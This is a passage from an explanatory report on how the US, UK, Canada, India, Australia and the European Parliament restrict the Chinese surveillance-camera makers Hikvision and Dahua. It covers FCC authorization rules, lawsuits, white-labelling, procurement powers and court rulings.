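| Another brand's camera with a Hikvision board, application filed after 13 October 2026 | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The police station counts as both public safety and a government facility. The power station is a private business, but generating electricity is one of the 55 national functions, so a plant of any importance very likely counts as critical infrastructure. If a city owned the plant, it would be a government facility, so the dealer could not have sold it the camera in August either.

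The shop can buy the 2021 model but not the new one, even if the two are nearly identical. The new model lacks authorization, which Hikvision cannot get for any customer until the FCC approves its compliance plan. That approval would also allow other brands to use Hikvision boards in new cameras for shops.

The other brand's earlier camera remains on sale because the parts ban applies only to new authorizations. But if Hikvision designed or assembled the whole camera, rather than supplying only the board, the FCC could treat it as a Hikvision product, whatever the label. Section 889 also still applies, so a federal agency may be barred from buying a camera that the FCC allows to be sold.

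Dealers have to know where the cameras will go. An installer who visits the site can find this out fairly easily, but a distributor who sells boxed cameras over a counter may not know whether one will end up in a shop or a police station.

### Hikvision's second lawsuit

Hikvision returned to the same appeals court on 3 December 2025 to challenge the FCC's new power over older models. In *Hikvision USA v. FCC*, No. 25-1274, it argues only that the agency may consider radio interference, but not national security, when authorizing equipment. The company said it wanted to protect its "established market rights" and its customers' interests, according to *China's Hikvision Sues Challenging FCC Rules*.

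The FCC replied in April 2026 that Hikvision had no standing to sue because it had not shown the concrete and impending harm that federal courts require. The agency argued that the October 2025 rule only created a procedure and that staff might still decide not to restrict anything. In June, staff restricted Hikvision's older models. This makes the FCC's argument look weaker in practice, but not necessarily in law, because it concerned the harm Hikvision faced when it filed the case. Even if the court accepts the argument, Hikvision might be able to challenge the June order separately.

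The FCC defended its authority by arguing that the 2024 ruling had already settled the question and that Congress had told it to serve "the national defense" when it created the agency in 1934. The 2024 case was about new authorizations, so it may not decide what the FCC can do to old ones. The Secure Equipment Act supports the agency's position more strongly. In it, Congress told the FCC not to adopt rules for revoking older authorizations in the proceeding then under way, but said it could do so later. Congress probably would not have written this if the FCC could consider only interference. The power to revoke an authorization also seems to include the milder step of stopping sales.

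The case was due for oral argument in October 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Dahua made a similar argument about authority while the FCC was still drafting the rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Manufacturer Says FCC Lacks Authority to Expand Import Bans* reported that Dahua's lawyer, Andrew Lipman, added that staff could impose a ban without showing any specific harm, and that Dahua cameras "do not need to be connected to the Internet". A camera on an isolated network is much harder to attack from abroad, but many buyers want to watch their cameras from a phone, and the FCC has no practical way to make sure a camera stays offline after someone buys it.

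### White-labelling and Dahua's exit

White-labelling means selling one company's equipment under another company's brand. It makes bans harder to comply with, because a school might refuse a Dahua camera and then buy the same model under another name. Section 889 and the Covered List both apply to equipment that the named companies produce, so a new label does not exempt it, and the buyer still has to find out who made it.

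In October 2025 the FCC clarified that rebranding a product or moving part of its manufacturing elsewhere does not exempt it from the ban. The agency considers all the circumstances, including who had substantial control over design, development, manufacture or assembly. This test is harder to evade than one based only on factory location, but also harder for an honest importer to apply. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), a draft of the July order, included proposals to curb white-labelling and require more information about where components come from. In the adopted order, the FCC also asks for comments on white-labelling.

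From March 2027, online marketplaces that hold the goods must show a device's FCC identification number, which buyers can look up in the agency's database. Marketplaces that only list other sellers' goods have until June 2027. Used devices and small sellers are exempt. The number leads to the company that obtained the authorization, which may not be the manufacturer, so it helps buyers only if the application was honest.

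Dahua has sold its main American businesses. It bought Lorex, a home security camera brand, in 2018 and sold it to the Taiwanese company Skywatch around the end of 2022. In early 2024 it sold the North American business of its subsidiary Dahua Technology USA to Luminys. In early 2025 the FCC began to question whether some Luminys products were eligible for authorization, and it set their approvals aside. It ended its review in January 2026, after Dahua dissolved the US subsidiary and Luminys confirmed that it no longer sold Dahua-branded equipment in the country, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *FCC Clears Luminys Equipment, Ends National Security Review*.

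A change of owner does not show who makes a company's cameras, because a former subsidiary can keep buying from Dahua and sell the products under another name. Texas sued Lorex in 2026, more than three years after Dahua sold the company.

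## How the UK and other governments restrict the companies

Most other governments have used narrower measures than the US sales bans. The UK, Australia and the European Parliament removed cameras from their own buildings, and Canada closed Hikvision's local business. But India stopped both companies from selling new internet-connected cameras to anyone. All except the European Parliament acted on security grounds, although British politicians had first objected to the cameras because of Xinjiang.

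### How the UK came to act

In July 2021, the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee found that Hikvision cameras were used throughout Xinjiang and were the main camera technology in the internment camps. It said the UK should not allow equipment from companies such as Hikvision and Dahua to operate in the country. Hikvision called the allegations unsubstantiated. The committee's recommendation was not binding, and the government did not adopt it.

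In June 2021, leaked footage from a Hikvision camera showed the UK health secretary, Matt Hancock, kissing an aide in breach of Covid rules, and he resigned. Some ministries then began removing the company's equipment, Morningstar reported, and in 2022 the health department banned new purchases. Anyone with access to the recordings could have leaked the footage, so it is not evidence of Chinese spying.

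On 24 November 2022, the senior minister Oliver Dowden announced the main British measure. He told Parliament that departments must stop installing visual surveillance equipment at "sensitive sites" if it comes from a company subject to China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges organisations and citizens to help the country's intelligence services. His statement, in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 24th November 2022* (2022), does not name Hikvision or Dahua. It applies equally to both because it depends on the law a company must obey, not on who owns it.

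Dowden also advised departments to keep such equipment off their core networks at all sites, and to consider replacing existing equipment at sensitive sites before scheduled upgrades. The government needed no new law for this because it was deciding what to put in its own buildings. Dowden's reasons were the threat to the UK and the growing "capability and connectivity" of surveillance systems. He cited no example of spying or flaw in a particular camera.

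A Hikvision spokesman said it was "categorically false" to portray the company as a threat to national security. That may be true of everything Hikvision has done so far, but the instruction was about what Chinese law could require of it in future, a risk the company can do little to disprove.

### Sensitive sites and everything else

The UK government does not publish a list of sensitive sites. Security teams in each department identify them using common criteria, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Surveillance* (2023). Ministers have said these sites include buildings that routinely hold secret material and buildings that ministers regularly use. The answer did not give the number of sites or cameras.

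According to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, the Conservative MP Iain Duncan Smith told the Commons that he did not understand the phrase. He considered every government site sensitive by nature and gave the Department for Work and Pensions as an example. His objection was reasonable, because a benefits office holds personal details that a foreign intelligence service might want, even if it holds no state secrets. But a rule covering every government building would have cost much more and taken longer to carry out.

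The removal commitment does not cover councils, police forces or the rest of the wider public sector. A minister confirmed that the new procurement law did not oblige police to remove Chinese-made cameras either, according to *Government admits that while they are removing Hikvision cameras on security grounds* (Lord Alton, 2023). The minister said public bodies could choose to copy the policy and some police forces had done so. Biometric Update reported in 2025 that Hikvision cameras are common in Scotland's public CCTV networks. Private owners face no ban, though the UK's National Protective Security Authority has issued guidance for operators worried about the equipment, according to its *Security Update on Surveillance Equipment* (2023).

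As a result, the instruction protects places where a spy might learn state secrets, but it does little about cameras that watch the public. A council's cameras probably record far more people than the cameras at a ministry's entrance. Someone worried mainly about mass surveillance, or about public money going to companies that worked in Xinjiang, would have started with the councils.

### The removal timetable

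Six days after Dowden's statement, the House of Lords added a clause to the Procurement Bill that would have required a published timeline for removing installed equipment. Lord Alton, who proposed it, said he wanted Hikvision out of public procurement. The minister in charge of the bill opposed the clause because the bill dealt with new contracts, not installed equipment.

Hikvision (2023) told the Commons committee on the bill that politicians were presuming its guilt and that any investigation under the clause would look biased. It proposed requiring ministers to publish a timeline only if they had "established evidence" of a supplier's involvement in modern slavery, genocide or crimes against humanity. This wording would have set a very high standard of proof and left out security. Hikvision had already denied knowingly taking part in abuses, so the change would have posed little risk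 to it.

In June 2023 the UK government promised to publish a timeline for replacing the equipment at sensitive sites, and it did so in April 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 29th April 2024* (2024). The vast majority of sites had never used the equipment, and about half of those that had were finished replacing it. The government expected that share to reach about 70% by October 2024 and 100% by April 2025. A Foreign Office (FCDO) letter to Lord Alton that year gave similar figures and, unlike the original instruction, named Hikvision.

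On 18 November 2025, the government told Parliament that such equipment had been replaced at all the sensitive sites "originally identified" as having it, according to Hansard's *Written Statements* (2025). The statement did not give the completion date, so it is unclear whether departments met the April deadline. It is also unclear whether they have found more affected sites since the original count. The government has promised Parliament a yearly update, but it does not appear to have given another by early December 2026.

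### Powers the UK has not yet used

The UK can now extend restrictions to the bodies that the instruction left out. The Procurement Act 2023, which took effect on 24 February 2025, lets a minister put a supplier on a public debarment list and, on national security grounds, limit the exclusion to particular kinds of contract, according to the National Security Unit for Procurement (2026). For example, a minister could bar a camera company from police contracts but still let it supply leisure centres.

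Public bodies must exclude a listed supplier from the contracts its listing covers. They can also exclude an unlisted supplier from a single competition on security grounds, but most must first consult the government's procurement security unit. Dahua's *2023 Procurement Act*, a guide for customers, correctly points out that the law does not automatically ban Chinese products. Before listing a supplier, the government must investigate it, notify it and let it comment.

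Neither Hikvision nor Dahua appears to be on the debarment list. If a minister added them, the listing would affect new contracts but would not by itself lead to the removal of cameras already installed.

### Four other approaches

The measures differ most in whether they affect private buyers and whether installed cameras have to go. This table sets the UK beside the other four:

| Authority | Power | Ground | What the measure stops | Installed cameras | Private buyers |
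|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Instruction to departments | Security | New cameras at sensitive government sites | Removal from those sites | Not affected |
| Canada | Foreign investment law and a federal purchasing ban | Security | Hikvision's Canadian operations; federal purchase and use | Removal from federal use | May still buy through third parties |
| India | Mandatory certification before sale | Security | Sale of uncertified internet-connected cameras | No general removal order | Cannot buy uncertified new cameras |
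| Australia | Control of government buildings | Security | Hikvision and Dahua devices on government sites | Removal | Not affected |
| European Parliament | Resolution on its own budget | Human rights | Hikvision thermal cameras on its premises | Removal | Not affected |

### Canada closes a business but not a market

On 27 June 2025, the Canadian government ordered Hikvision Canada to stop operating at once and wind up its business within 120 days. The government acted under the Investment Canada Act, which lets it review foreign investments and take any measures it considers advisable to protect national security. Hikvision Canada had to cancel orders, end customer support and dismiss its 66 staff. It could not sell its stock to anyone operating in Canada.

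The same day, the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, banned federal departments, agencies and state-owned companies from buying or using Hikvision products. She also began a review of federal properties to ensure that older Hikvision equipment was no longer used. Private buyers can still get the cameras from affiliates abroad, though Joly encouraged Canadians to take note of the decision, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Neither measure named Dahua.

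According to the Federal Court's *Public Order and Reasons* (2025), Canadian officials argued that Chinese law and Hikvision's ties to the state left its technology and data open to exploitation, and that more sales would increase the risk of espionage. They pointed out that Hikvision's controlling shareholder was state-owned and that two of Hikvision's nine directors held posts on that shareholder's Communist Party committee.

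They also cited an Atlantic Council report that described Hikvision as a "Tier One" partner in a database of software flaws run by China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. According to the report, China had turned flaws from the database into weapons. This concern is more specific than a general argument about Chinese law, because a company that reports an unpatched flaw to an intelligence service may be giving it a way into the company's cameras. But the partnership does not establish that Hikvision handed over such a flaw or that anyone used one against Canada. Hikvision's head of information security, Chuck Davis, told the court that the company did not share flaws with governments for harmful purposes.

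Hikvision gave evidence that it had no access to customers' devices, encrypted their video and did not store it on its cloud servers, and that its cameras worked without the internet. Its Canadian arm said no foreign government had ever asked it for customer data. In a public reply, Hikvision blamed the order on bias against Chinese companies and said officials had not judged its technology on its merits. In a court filing covered by BNN Bloomberg (2025), it said most of its Canadian customers were small and medium-sized and "non-critical".

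The company asked the court for a judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the government acted lawfully and reasonably. It also asked for a stay, which would have suspended the order until the review was over. Hikvision Canada reopened in July 2025 under a temporary agreement with the government, but Justice Angela Furlanetto refused the stay in September.

Furlanetto accepted that there was a serious issue to try and that closure would do Hikvision irreparable harm. However, she ruled that the risk to the public outweighed the company's commercial losses. She also held its delay in notifying the government against it. Hikvision Canada started work in 2015 and should have given notice within 30 days, but did so only in November 2024, after officials contacted it.

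Hikvision's most practical objection was that closing its Canadian arm would make existing cameras less safe. Canadians could keep their cameras and buy more from third parties, but would lose local technical support and help with security patches. Furlanetto accepted that this support would be lost, though she thought others might be able to provide it. She thought the order was meant to limit the future spread of the cameras, so those still in use did not defeat its purpose. The objection still applies to a shop that already owns Hikvision cameras, because it gets no benefit from slower sales and has to find someone else to maintain the cameras.

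The court refused to suspend the closure order but did not decide whether it was lawful. Ljunggren and Goh wrongly reported for Reuters that the court had refused to set the order aside. Furlanetto said that reassessing the merits was not her role at that stage. She expected the remaining steps to take at least four months and a judgment to take probably several more. The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits by early December 2026. Hikvision has also given notice that it intends to seek arbitration under a 2014 investment treaty.

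A July 2026 copy of the Government of Canada's *National security decisions* still listed the closure order, with no later change. The same list shows that Canada ordered TikTok's local business to close in 2024, then let it continue in March 2026 in return for binding commitments. *Investment Canada Act*, a guide by the law firm Davies, suggests that the government may have become more willing to accept such commitments. Hikvision offered commitments during its own review without success, and its state ownership probably makes a similar deal harder.

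### India uses a product test

India's rule affects far more buyers than the British or Canadian measures. In April 2024, the electronics ministry introduced security requirements that CCTV cameras must meet to be sold. Manufacturers must disclose the origin of critical components, including the main processor, and have accredited laboratories test the cameras for weaknesses such as unauthorised remote access, according to The Pioneer's *CCTV norms tightened, Chinese companies hit*. The government's testing and certification body, STQC, handles the certificates.

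The ban on uncertified cameras began on 9 April 2025, but traders had until 31 March 2026 to sell imported stock. The certification consultancy MPR reported that the authorities then refused a further extension. Since April 2026, shops and households have therefore faced the same limits on new cameras as government offices. The rule covers sales and does not itself require anyone to remove cameras already installed.

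A Chinese manufacturer could in principle pass the tests, but PTI's *CCTV companies to sell only made-in-India products from Apr 1* (2026) reports that, according to CCTV traders, STQC had not certified any Chinese company's products. Free Press Journal's *India’s New CCTV Component Norms May End Chinese Presence From Market* reports that, according to industry executives, the government was refusing certificates to Hikvision, Dahua and TP-Link, and to products with Chinese chipsets. If the executives are right, Hikvision and Dahua could not get back into the market by fixing security flaws, because a camera's origin matters more than its test results.

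*Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other* (Krishnan, 2026) describes allegations that Pakistan's intelligence service used cheap, solar-powered Chinese cameras with mobile connections to spy in northern India. Spies who buy and install their own cameras do not need the manufacturer's help or a hidden flaw, so testing cameras for unauthorised access would not stop them. Restricting sales might stop them if the rules also kept such cameras off online marketplaces.

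In 2020, before certification began, India started requiring bidders from countries that share a land border with it, including China, to register with the authorities in order to compete for public contracts.

### Australia and the European Parliament clear their own buildings

The Australian opposition senator James Paterson questioned every federal department after officials could not tell him how many Chinese-made devices they had. In February 2023 he announced that there were at least 913 Hikvision and Dahua cameras, intercoms, entry systems and recorders in government buildings. In response, the defence minister, Richard Marles, promised to remove them from defence sites, and other departments made similar plans. Hikvision replied that it could not access its customers' video. As in the UK, the plans covered only buildings the government occupied and did not restrict private owners.

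The European Parliament acted earlier and for a different reason. During the pandemic it had used Hikvision thermal cameras to check visitors for fever. In April 2021, in a resolution on the Parliament's own spending, members called for the cameras to be removed, citing an unacceptable risk that Hikvision was contributing to human rights abuses through its work in Xinjiang. Better encryption or a security audit would not have answered this objection, because it concerned the company's conduct rather than its cameras. The Parliament then removed the cameras. The decision did not bind EU countries or private buyers and did not cover Dahua.
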